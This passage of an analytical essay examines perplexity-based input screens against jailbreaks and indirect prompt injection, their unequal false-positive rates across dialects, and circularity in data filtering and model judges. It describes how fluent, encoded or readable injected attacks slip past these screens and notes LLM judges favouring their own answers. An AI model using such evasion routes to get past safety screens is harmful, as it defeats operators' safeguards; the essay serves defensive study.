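*SoK* (2025), a benchmark of 13 guardrail configurations for chat models, tested a perplexity screen that follows Jain and colleagues' rule, but with Llama-2-7B as the reference model and with harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. When the protected model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 62 per cent of GCG strings passed the screen, compared with at most 1 per cent in the earlier test. The screen also had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 configurations on a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. Both results are consistent with a cut-off too high to stop much. The strings and the reference model also differed between the two tests,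 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off.

An operator can instead set the cut-off from a sample of harmless messages. This determines in advance what share of harmless messages the screen will wrongly flag, at least for traffic like the sample, but the share of attacks it catches still has to be measured.

### Combining perplexity with length

Alon and Kamfonas found that a cut-off based on GPT-2 perplexity alone would block too many harmless prompts, some of which scored ten times as high as the attacks. Most of these were very short, such as single words or brief phrases with code, misspellings, mathematics or words from other languages. GCG prompts are never very short, because each contains a complete request and a long string. A perplexity of 5,000 is therefore unremarkable in a three-token message but suspicious in a 50-token one.

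Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier, built from decision trees, on just perplexity and the number of tokens. Their data contained the GCG prompts, 79 attack prompts written by people, and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. They measured success with the F2 score:

F2 = 5 · precision · recall / (4 · precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the screen flags. F2 gives more weight to recall. A screen that catches every attack but is wrong in half its alarms scores 83 per cent, while one that is never wrong but misses half the attacks scores 56 per cent. On held-out prompts the results were:

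| Screen | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts. Its F2 scores imply no more than a few false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts, far fewer than Jain and colleagues' screens would have produced. However, the training and test prompts came from the same collections, and all the attacks came from one program with its default settings. The test shows that accounting for length resolves most of the confusion between these attacks and these harmless prompts, but not how the classifier would handle shorter strings or the messages people send to a particular product.

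### Perplexity checks in a guardrail product

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding safety checks to language model applications, includes perplexity checks. Its documentation page *Jailbreak Protection* describes two, both of which use GPT-2 large as the reference model.

One check computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of an input, where attackers usually place optimised strings, and flags the input if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It examines only inputs of more than 20 words, which avoids the short messages that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. The page reports that the check detected 49 of 50 GCG prompts, with a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent.

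The detection rate is weak evidence that the check works, because the default cut-off is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the check was bound to catch nearly all of them. A fair estimate would require testing on new strings. The false positive rate is more informative because the cut-off was not fitted to the harmless prompts, though these came from only a few datasets.

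The other check looks for the opposite pattern, long and predictable text. It divides the input's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. An input with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is flagged, while an input of the same length with a perplexity of 2,000 scores 1 and passes. Attack prompts written by people are often long and fluent, and in NVIDIA's data the median score was 47 for attacks and 2.4 for harmless prompts.

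This check caught 31 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of the harmless prompts. Many of the false alarms resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a model. According to the documentation, the check is generally safe for simple question answering, where users seldom send such texts. The documentation also cautions that both checks will flag much more harmless text if the input is code or is not in English.

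The screen also fails if the library cannot reach the server that computes perplexity. The library logs the failure but lets the request through and returns no error to the application. The documentation therefore advises operators to monitor the server and add checks that do not depend on an outside service.

### Unreadable and readable attacks on Gemini

A model that works as an agent also reads text that its user did not write. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email or a calendar invitation and waits for the model to retrieve it. A screen can score the retrieved text separately from the user's request, so a long conversation does not dilute the score.

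Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind evaluated such a screen. In simulated conversations, the attacker's text tried to make Gemini send out private information, such as the user's passport number. One attack method, a beam search, produced unreadable tokens, while two others produced natural language. Against the unreadable attacks, the screen's results were:

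| Model attacked | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with strings made on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

In a separate comparison of window lengths, 20 tokens worked best, catching 81 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Jain and colleagues had found that 10 tokens worked best on average, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that 20 was consistently worse than shorter windows. The best length evidently depends on the strings and the reference model, so an operator has to test different lengths for each screen.

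The screen did poorly against the readable attacks. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues set the cut-off so that the screen flagged 1 per cent of harmless text. The best attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even though it was not designed to evade the screen. The researchers expected this, because natural language has no marked peaks in perplexity. They also considered a 1 per cent false positive rate high, though it is well below the rates that Jain and colleagues reported. At that rate, an assistant that reads 100 emails a day would wrongly reject about one a day.

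This design can show how much protection the screen adds to Gemini itself when the attacker controls only the retrieved text. It does not measure how often attacks succeed against Google's products, which have other safeguards around the model. The test on Gemini 2.0 also covered only one scenario, in which a calendar entry contains a request for a passport number.

### Fluent and encoded requests

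Harmful requests in fluent language generally pass a perplexity screen. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught none of the 23 human-written prompts in its test set. In *SoK*, every prompt from the eight attack types other than GCG passed, and most of these types use readable text.

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), reached the same result with newer models. They collected 100 fluent attack prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested a perplexity filter with 10-token windows at five cut-offs, alongside six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks.

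The 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of model and cut-off. A prompt that stays below the lowest cut-off also stays below the other four, so the extra cut-offs add little evidence. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of fluent attacks, zero detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3 per cent. With 3,000 separate prompts, that limit would be about 0.1 per cent.

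Pratap and colleagues conclude that no cut-off could catch these prompts without discarding most harmless traffic. But they give no false positive rate for the filter, so the audit is good evidence of what the filter missed but not of how much harmless traffic a stricter one would discard. Passing the filter did not guarantee that an attack would work. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence in place, while the other two complied with 24 and 56.

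A perplexity screen can also miss text that people can't read. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, disguised about 20,000 English prompts with five simple ciphers and encodings, then scored the originals and the disguised versions with three small language models. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the two groups. One likely reason is that some encodings are very regular. Binary code, for instance, uses only two digits, so a model has few plausible tokens to choose from at each step.

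### What scoring costs

Scoring takes the least computation when the protected model scores its own inputs, as in Jain and colleagues' test. The model has to process the prompt anyway, and this produces the token probabilities used to calculate perplexity. Shi and colleagues note that a careful implementation might therefore need no extra computation. The operator must have access to those probabilities, though, which companies that sell access to a closed model may not provide.

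If the screen uses a separate reference model, that model has to process every input, which adds delay. NVIDIA timed GPT-2 large on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens. The check averaged 115 milliseconds on a GPU, where it ran in its own container, and about 2 seconds on a CPU, which is a noticeable wait in a conversation. Inputs longer than 1,024 tokens take more time because GPT-2 can't process that many tokens at once.

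A larger reference model also takes up more memory. In *SoK*, the screen with Llama-2-7B added a negligible delay but needed about as much graphics memory as Llama Guard, a classifier of unsafe text that Meta built from the same model. A perplexity screen therefore needs much less memory than a trained safety classifier only if the operator reuses the protected model's probabilities or chooses a small reference model. For encoded text, Zychlinski and Kainan avoid the reference model by computing the average number of characters per token, which requires only the tokenizer.

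Some operators may want to use a perplexity screen to save money by running a better check on fewer prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. They then ran a windowed perplexity screen first and sent Llama Guard only the prompts it flagged as suspicious. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2 per cent of which were attacks, this cut calls to one version of Llama Guard by 18.2 per cent and to another by 13.5 per cent, with little change in overall accuracy.

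The harmless prompts in that stream had unusually high perplexity, so the saving might be larger on ordinary traffic. But all the attacks in the stream contained optimised strings, so the test could not measure how many fluent harmful requests Llama Guard would miss only because the screen did not pass them on.

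## Whose harmless messages does the screen stop?

A screen applies one perplexity cut-off to everyone, so it more often stops harmless messages from people whose ordinary writing has high perplexity under the reference model. Jain and colleagues measured average false positive rates of 6 and 9 per cent for their two screens, but the rates for some groups can be much higher than such averages.

### How one cut-off produces unequal error rates

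Perplexity has a long upper tail, so its logarithm is easier to work with. Suppose that the log-perplexity of harmless messages follows a normal distribution in two groups of users, A and B. The standard deviations are equal, but group B's mean is d standard deviations higher. If the operator puts the cut-off k standard deviations above group A's mean, the false positive rates are:

- Group A: 1 − Φ(k)
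- Group B: 1 − Φ(k − d)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. To flag 1 per cent of group A's messages, the operator sets k to 2.33. If d is 1, that cut-off is only 1.33 standard deviations above group B's mean, and the screen flags 9.2 per cent of group B's messages. Other cut-offs give these rates:

| Group A | Group B, mean 0.5 SD higher | Group B, mean 1 SD higher |
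|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 5% | 13% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

A higher cut-off lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them. In the last column, group B's rate is about 4 times group A's in the top row and 18 times in the bottom row.

The operator may not notice that the screen flags one group's harmless messages more often than another's. If group B sends a tenth of the harmless messages, and the screen flags 9 per cent of those but 1 per cent of group A's, the overall false positive rate is 1.8 per cent, yet half of the false alarms are messages from group B.

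A group can also have a high rate of flagged messages because their perplexity varies more. If a group had the same mean as group A but 1.5 times the standard deviation, the 1 per cent cut-off would flag 6 per cent of its messages. This may happen to people who send many short messages, since perplexity is least stable on short texts.

Researchers usually report gaps between groups as average perplexities, but the effect of a gap on false positives also depends on how much perplexity varies within each group. If one group's typical perplexity is twice the other's, and the screen stops 1 per cent of the lower group's harmless messages, the rate for the higher group depends on the standard deviation of log-perplexity. With a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms, the higher group is one standard deviation above the other, and the screen stops about 9 per cent of its harmless messages.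 With a standard deviation of 1.4, it stops about 3 per cent.

### False positive rates by group and content

Jain and colleagues, Alon and Kamfonas, and NVIDIA report false positives for whole sets of harmless prompts. They give no separate rates for any dialect, for second-language writers, for people who mix languages, for people with disabilities or for messages with spelling errors. Nobody else appears to have published a perplexity screen's false positive rate by dialect.

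For code, mathematics and languages other than English, there are only warnings from Alon and Kamfonas and from NVIDIA, with no figures for how often the screen stops harmless messages. Alon and Kamfonas's harmless pool included 10,000 prompts about Python code, but they did not report how many of these a cut-off would flag. Shi and colleagues say that web addresses are also naturally improbable, and doubt that one cut-off can suit prompts on every topic.

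Some messages have no perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found single-word messages such as "yes", "thanks" and "continue" among about 7,000 that people had sent to GPT-4, and GPT-2 returned an undefined value for them. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a one-token message leaves no predictions to average. Such messages make sense only as replies, but a screen that scores each message separately doesn't take the earlier conversation into account.

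Direct measurements by dialect do exist for another kind of filter. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests classifiers that look for unsafe content in prompts to image generators, using versions of the prompts in several varieties of English. One classifier, NSFW-T, had these false positive rates:

| Variety | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% |
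| African American Language | 32.4% |
| Indian English | 15.7% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% |

Another filter in the same study, OMod, erred in the opposite direction, missing more toxic content when that content was in dialect. These filters do not measure perplexity, and dialect affects them so differently that neither result can be used to estimate its effect on a perplexity screen. The study does show that testing a filter by dialect is practical.

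### Perplexity gaps between matched dialect texts

The closest evidence on perplexity itself comes from studies that compare African American Language (AAL) with the same content in White Mainstream English (WME). *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) uses 346 AAL texts, including tweets, Reddit posts, recorded conversations and lyrics, which annotators rewrote in WME. The researchers hid words and phrases in both versions and measured how improbable the hidden text was under GPT-3, T5 and BART. Perplexity was generally higher for AAL. The gap was largest for verb phrases, where AAL has forms that WME lacks, such as "gone" for the future in "I'm gone do it later". The two sets had almost the same number of words, 5,632 and 5,665, so length probably doesn't explain the gap.

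Two later studies give figures for newer models. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), AAL speakers rewrote more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from real AAL tweets, which Gemini 3 Flash translated into WME. The researchers split each tweet in two and measured the perplexity of the second part given the first. Some of the average perplexities were:

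| Texts | Model | WME | AAL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | Llama-3.1-70B | 9.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Reasoning problems | Phi-3-Medium | 5.9 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning problems | Phi-3-Mini | 7.1 | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Tweets | Llama-3.1-70B | 15.5 | 67.7 | 4.4 |
| Tweets | Phi-3-Medium | 20.6 | 85.8 | 4.2 |
| Tweets | Gemma-3-27B | 56.3 | 133.4 | 2.4 |
| Tweets | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28.1 | 142.8 | 5.1 |

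Of the six models that the researchers tested on tweets, Gemma had the smallest ratio and DeepSeek the largest. Llama and Phi-3-Medium were in both studies, and their ratios were about twice as large for tweets as for reasoning problems. The informality of tweets may explain part of this difference. But a language model wrote the WME versions of the tweets, and such text tends to be predictable to other models, which would raise the ratio for reasons unrelated to dialect. The reasoning problems have a different weakness, because their WME versions came from well-known benchmarks that the models may have seen in training.

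Both studies may therefore overstate the effect of dialect, though the direction is the same in every model. If the averages reflect typical messages, doubling perplexity would raise a false positive rate of 1 per cent to between 3 and 9 per cent under the two spreads assumed above, and quadrupling it would raise the rate to between 9 and 36 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because neither study applied a screen's cut-off and the number of false alarms depends on the most improbable messages rather than on the average.

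Scoring a message together with the person's earlier messages might not remove the gap. In the study of tweets, all six models gave lower perplexity to continuations in White Mainstream English than to those in African American Language (AAL), even when the preceding words were in AAL.

Spelling errors can raise perplexity as much as dialect does. The researchers who used the reasoning problems also altered words and characters in the WME versions until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAL versions. A screen based only on perplexity cannot distinguish a hurried typist's message from one written in correct AAL.

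### Social class in film and television dialogue

Class differences are less consistent. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B to measure the perplexity of lines from 19 films and television series, which they classified by the class and race of the main characters. They conclude that lower status goes with higher perplexity, and several of their comparisons support this. Among American series, lines from shows about lower-class Black characters averaged 329, compared with 260 for shows about middle- and upper-class Black characters. However, shows about upper-class white characters averaged 302, compared with 275 for those about lower-class white characters. All of the upper-class white lines came from one comedy, *Arrested Development*, so its writing style may explain that figure.

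Cercas Curry and colleagues also report standard deviations, which allow a rough estimate of error rates. If log-perplexity is normally distributed in each group, a Mistral-7B cut-off that flags 1 per cent of middle-class lines would flag these shares of the others:

| Class of main characters | Mean perplexity | Estimated share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 253 | 1.0% |
| Lower | 295 | 1.5% |
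| Upper | 288 | 1.5% |
| Lower and middle | 443 | 2.8% |

On these figures, the screen would stop lines from lower-class and upper-class characters equally often. The standard deviation of log-perplexity is 1.3 to 1.4, so even sizeable differences between groups' averages produce fairly small differences in their error rates. But these are short lines written for fictional characters, and the researchers removed capitals and punctuation before scoring them. Real users' messages could have a quite different spread.

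### Other languages and mixed-language messages

Many screens use GPT-2 as the reference model, and its training text was overwhelmingly English. A Spanish or Polish message contains word sequences that were rare in that text, which is the likely reason for NVIDIA's warning. The effect may differ between scripts, though. GPT-2's tokenizer splits a Thai character into several bytes, and the first byte often makes the next easy to predict. Thai text can therefore have a lower perplexity per token than expected for a language so rare in the training text. An operator would have to measure each language separately, because neither the number of speakers nor the amount of text online determines the score.

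Windowed screens pose a particular problem for people who switch languages within a message. A user might write nine English sentences and quote a landlord's reply in Tagalog. A whole-prompt screen might pass this message, but a windowed screen isolates the quotation just as it would an attack string. This isolation makes windowed screens better at catching attacks, but it could also make them worse for bilingual users and for anyone who pastes in an address or a line of code.

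### Speech and writing affected by disability

Dementia research provides some evidence that a person's condition can affect the perplexity of their speech, but the results are mixed. *A Tale of Two Perplexities* (2020) reviews earlier studies of speech transcripts. In one, stories told by people with mild cognitive impairment had significantly higher cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, than those of a comparison group. Another found a difference in perplexity for people with semantic dementia, which affects knowledge of words. In a follow-up using a model trained on general conversation, the scores did not separate patients from the comparison group.

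Whether a difference appears may therefore depend on the reference model. These transcripts can't be used to estimate a false positive rate for typed messages, and findings about dementia are a poor guide to other conditions. Dyslexia, for example, can affect spelling without affecting word choice or sentence structure.

### Second-language writers and AI-text detectors

A well-known study of second-language writers concerns a tool that flags text at the other end of the scale. AI-text detectors try to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and many treat high predictability as a sign of machine writing. In simplified form, the two tools use opposite rules:

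- AI-text detector: flag x if PPL(x) < t
- Screen for attack strings: flag x if PPL(x) > T

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on human-written essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written 61 per cent of 91 essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, but almost none of 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils. All seven misjudged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

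Liang and colleagues then used ChatGPT to change the essays' wording. When it simplified the American essays to read as if a non-native speaker had written them, their perplexity fell and the detectors misclassified more of them. When it gave the TOEFL essays more native-sounding words, the detectors misclassified fewer of them. This is good evidence that predictable wording contributed to the errors. Comparing the two groups could not establish this alone, because the writers also differed in age and task.

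The same TOEFL essays would probably pass a screen for high perplexity, because the low perplexity that led detectors to flag them puts them far below the cut-off. The 61 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that attack screens stop second-language writers. These screens might still stop the same writers' chat messages, which, unlike a long, careful exam essay, may be short and contain misspellings, unusual word combinations or words from another language, all of which can raise perplexity.

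The essays also came from a single Chinese educational forum, and the detectors date from 2023. Newer detectors may use perplexity differently. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) shuffle a text, examine how its perplexity changes, and report low error rates across 18 languages. But a detector can handle Spanish well and still misjudge a Spanish speaker's English.

Some attack screens flag predictable text. NVIDIA's, for example, flags long inputs with low perplexity. A long, plainly worded request from a second-language writer could trigger this check because its wording is predictable, which is also why the detectors misclassified the TOEFL essays. NVIDIA gives no false positive rate for such writers.

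### What a false alarm costs

If the screen blocks a harmless message, the user gets no answer and has to guess why. Sending it again in the same dialect will probably produce a similar score. In practice, the user has to work around the screen's error by rewriting the message in a dialect to which the reference model assigns a higher probability.

False alarms do more harm if the operator also uses flags to identify malicious users, as Jain and colleagues suggest. Suppose an operator suspends any account with three or more flags in 100 messages, and each harmless message independently has the same chance of a false alarm. The operator would suspend about 8 per cent of innocent users at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and more than 99 per cent at a rate of 9.2 per cent.

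When the screen checks retrieved documents, it may stop messages from people who aren't using the system. If an assistant drops an email from a relative or a customer because of its perplexity, the user may not know that they wrote, and the sender gets no error message to respond to.

Sending flagged messages to a second check is much gentler on users than blocking them. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test, so a user whose message passes the second check loses little. NVIDIA's tutorial *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* describes a stronger check in which a language model judges whether each input is safe. Because this can be expensive to run on every prompt, NVIDIA offers the perplexity checks as a cheaper alternative. Nothing corrects a false alarm if an operator uses perplexity instead of the stronger check, but most false alarms may end in a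 short delay if the operator uses perplexity to choose which messages get the stronger check.

A second check can still leave the groups unequal. Suppose that it wrongly rejects 15 per cent of the harmless messages it receives from group A and 30 per cent of those from group B, a gap similar to the one NSFW-T showed between Standard American English and AAL. The results would be:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
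|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the perplexity screen | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| Rejected after the second check | 0.15% | 2.8% | 18 |

Both groups lose far fewer messages than if the screen blocked them directly, but group B's relative disadvantage doubles.

Jain and colleagues also tested paraphrasing flagged messages, which avoids a refusal but may change the request. In the 2023 study of AAL and WME, human judges found that models often lost the meaning of AAL when they rewrote it in WME. ChatGPT turned "been wilding since a juvi", which the annotator had understood as being wild since youth, into a sentence about time in juvenile detention. Newer models may make fewer such errors. Three AAL speakers checked 2,000 of the examples that Gemini 3 Flash translated for the 2026 study and judged them largely favourably. But a correct paraphrase may not be enough. Models told to restate the AAL reasoning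 problems in standard English before solving them generally did better, but still not as well as they ordinarily did on the WME versions, and the longer responses cost more to generate.

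## Is it circular to let one model define normal text?

It can be circular in four ways. A perplexity filter uses one model's predictions to define normal text. The text that passes can then shape the next reference model, the web, the measure of success, or the filter on user inputs to a deployed model.

| Loop | How it works | Status in pretraining filters |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | A reference model learns from text that earlier filters approved, then filters more text | Observed for single steps, not over many rounds |
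| Web | People publish model-written text, which scores as probable and passes the next crawl's filter | Parts observed, the whole inferred from other systems |
| Measurement | Developers judge a perplexity filter by perplexity | Observed |
| Screening | Text that a data filter removed later looks abnormal to an input screen | Inferred |

### When a loss compounds

Suppose that a dialect makes up 5 per cent of a pool of text, and that a filter keeps 90 per cent of the standard text but only 50 per cent of the dialect text. Of 1,000 pages, 855 standard pages and 25 dialect pages remain, so the dialect's share is 2.8 per cent. If a second round filters what is left at the same rates, the share falls to 1.6 per cent, and a third round brings it to 0.9 per cent. Each round multiplies the ratio of dialect text to standard text by 5/9:

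dₙ / sₙ = (5/9)ⁿ · d₀ / s₀

Here d and s are the amounts of dialect and standard text, and n is the number of rounds. After ten rounds the dialect would make up about 0.015 per cent of the pool.

The obvious objection is that developers do not keep filtering the same text. They usually build a new corpus from fresh Common Crawl snapshots. If every snapshot contains 5 per cent dialect and the filter's rates stay the same, the filtered corpus contains 2.8 per cent every time, so dialect is still lost but the loss does not grow.

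The loss grows only if one round of filtering affects the next. This happens most simply when a developer starts from a corpus that someone else has already filtered, as Marion and colleagues and Ankner and colleagues both did. The filter can also become harsher. If a new reference model is trained on text with less dialect, and its pass rate for dialect drops from 50 to 40 per cent, dialect makes up 2.3 per cent of the filtered text from a fresh crawl instead of 2.8. The dialect disappears only if the pass rate keeps falling towards zero.

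The crawl can also change. If models wrote a quarter of its text and none of that text was in the dialect, the dialect's share would be 3.75 per cent before filtering and 2.1 per cent afterwards.

### Reference models trained on filtered text

CCNet's filter largely avoids this circularity because its reference models were trained on Wikipedia, not on web text that had already been filtered. Other developers have reused those models, including in RedPajama and in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*. Several corpora therefore share one definition of normal text, and a page that scores badly in one will score badly in the others. But the reference models are not retrained on the filtered text, so their errors do not grow.

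Difficulty pruning is more open to the charge of circularity, since its reference model trains on a sample of the pool being filtered. Seo and colleagues point out that most web datasets have already gone through rule-based filters, so a reference model trained on such a dataset isn't trained on the text those rules removed. LegalOne's developers went further and filtered text with Qwen3, whose training text another company had selected.

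Filtering a corpus does not necessarily push it towards the text that a later filter favours. *Dolma* (2024) compared its rule-based filters with CCNet's perplexity groups, which put 21.9 per cent of the text in the group closest to Wikipedia, 28.5 per cent in the middle group and 49.6 per cent in the furthest. To the developers' surprise, the rules left these proportions unchanged. The groups are broad, though, so a dialect could have lost text from all three without changing the proportions.

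The clearest cases of inheritance involve quality classifiers. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how Meta used Llama 2 to score sample texts, trained a classifier on the scores, and used it to choose pretraining text for Llama 3. The FineWeb-Edu classifier in turn learned from scores that Llama 3 produced. Older models therefore influence what newer ones learn from, but these examples do not show what, if anything, was lost from one generation to the next.

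### Model-written text in the crawl

The web loop needs a large supply of model-written text, which now exists. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, about one in four crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

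Model-written text also tends to have low perplexity, because models usually generate tokens that they assign high probability. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared human-written passages with model-written versions meant to have the same meaning. The model-written versions had lower perplexity in every collection, under both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

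A filter that selects for low perplexity should therefore increase the share of model-written text in a corpus. If a quarter of the pages were model-written, and the filter kept 60 per cent of those but 30 per cent of the rest, model-written pages would make up 40 per cent of the filtered corpus.

This pattern did not appear in one test of a realistic pipeline. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and generated comments on the same videos with 35 models. They joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and applied standard pretraining filters, including a perplexity filter based on the work of Ankner and colleagues. The pipeline kept the most text from humans and from groups of several models that had each been told which aspect of the video to discuss. It kept less of the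 text generated by a single model.

Tripto and colleagues conclude that diversity helps text survive filtering. Their pipeline also removed near-duplicates, which would remove more text from a repetitive model whatever the text's perplexity, so the result does not show the effect of the perplexity filter alone. It is still evidence against assuming that a whole pipeline will favour model-written text just because the text is predictable.

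Some perplexity filters counteract this loop. *Fanar* (2025), a paper on an Arabic-centred AI platform, removed the 5 per cent of text with the highest perplexity from each dataset. For the last pass of training, it also removed text with low perplexity. A filter that keeps only text of middling perplexity would discard the most predictable model-written pages.

### The dispute over perplexity in retrieval

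Model-written text could also spread through search. Neural retrievers, which are usually built from pretrained language models, score each document's relevance to a query. Several popular retrievers rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. If web search does the same, people will find and copy more model-written text, and later crawls will contain more of it. Researchers disagree about whether low perplexity causes the higher ranking.

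In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that it does. They had Llama 2 rewrite human passages at different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable tokens. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity but nearly the same meaning. They measured perplexity with BERT, which predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so they used a variant of the usual formula. For the retriever ANCE, the correlation between average perplexity and average relevance was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. Correlations between averages can be strong even when the relation between individual documents is weak.

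They then estimated the size of the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With a single yes-or-no predictor, the result reduces to a ratio:

β = (R_model − R_human) / (P_model − P_human)

R is the average relevance score and P is the average perplexity of each kind of document. If the model-written versions score 0.3 higher and their perplexity is 10 lower, β is −0.03. The estimate of β was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and significantly negative in 10.

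This calculation assumes that perplexity causes the whole difference in relevance. That is valid only if authorship affects the score in no other way, but Huang and colleagues found that model-written passages also use more specific vocabulary. Wang and colleagues show that subtracting β times a document's perplexity from its score reduces or reverses the preference in most tests. This correction is useful, but it would work even if perplexity were only a marker of model-written text, so its success does not establish that perplexity causes the preference.

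Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers at several stages of training. The most informative results are for Contriever. Each figure is the difference between the ranking scores for human-written and model-written passages, counting only the top result, as a percentage of their average. A positive figure means the retriever favoured human-written text.

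| Training of Contriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Before supervised fine-tuning | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Fine-tuned on MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the dataset's human-written passages | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Fine-tuned on Llama 2 rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

MS MARCO is a widely used collection of queries and matching passages. The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because the passages differ only in wording. Training on the rewrites instead of the originals moved the preference towards model-written text for all four retrievers on both datasets. Training on MS MARCO did so in only five of those eight cases, a less uniform effect than the paper's summary suggests.

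Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity directly. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever to compute perplexity from the retriever's own representations, and counted how often the passage with lower perplexity also received the higher relevance score. Chance would give 50 per cent. On SciFact, Contriever scored 42.2 per cent before fine-tuning on MS MARCO and 46.1 per cent afterwards. These results count against the perplexity explanation, but not decisively. Fine-tuning changes the retriever but not the prediction layer, so the two may no longer be compatible, and noisy perplexities would pull the result towards 50 per cent.

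Huang and colleagues' explanation fits most of both sets of results. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection. A retriever trained on them can learn to give higher scores to text with the features of smooth, specific prose, which model-written text shares. All five retrievers trained mainly on such relevance labels favoured model-written text on all 14 datasets, while other retrievers varied. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was only −0.021 to −0.033. Those scores depend mostly on subject matter, so a small correlation does not rule out an effect of perplexity between two equally relevant passages.

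The evidence favours training data as the cause, with perplexity as one rough sign of what the retriever has learned. Unlike a retriever, a perplexity filter uses perplexity by design. The dispute is therefore relevant to how model-written text spreads through search, but much less relevant to how much of it a data filter keeps.

### Familiar text and model judges

A similar problem arises when language models grade text, and developers use such grades to build quality classifiers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices between two chatbot answers with people's choices. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other chatbot's.

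GPT-4 does not provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity, so Wataoka and colleagues used open models to study why models overrate their own text. Most of these models chose low-perplexity answers more often than people did, even when the answers were not their own. The researchers concluded that models overrate familiar text, and that their own text is the most familiar to them.

Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge, where the judge's own answers and its rivals' are similarly familiar. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared pairs of answers in different languages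 and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. When an English and a Chinese answer had equal perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose the English one.

Using a model's grade instead of perplexity may therefore still be circular. However, these experiments looked at grades of chatbot answers and did not measure which web pages a classifier would keep.

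### Repeated training on generated text

Researchers have studied the last step of the web loop by repeatedly training models on generated data. This can make the models' outputs less varied, an effect called model collapse. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), each language model was trained only on its predecessor's output, and variety declined until the outputs were all the same by generation 39. Adding fresh data in each generation slowed the decline but did not stop it.

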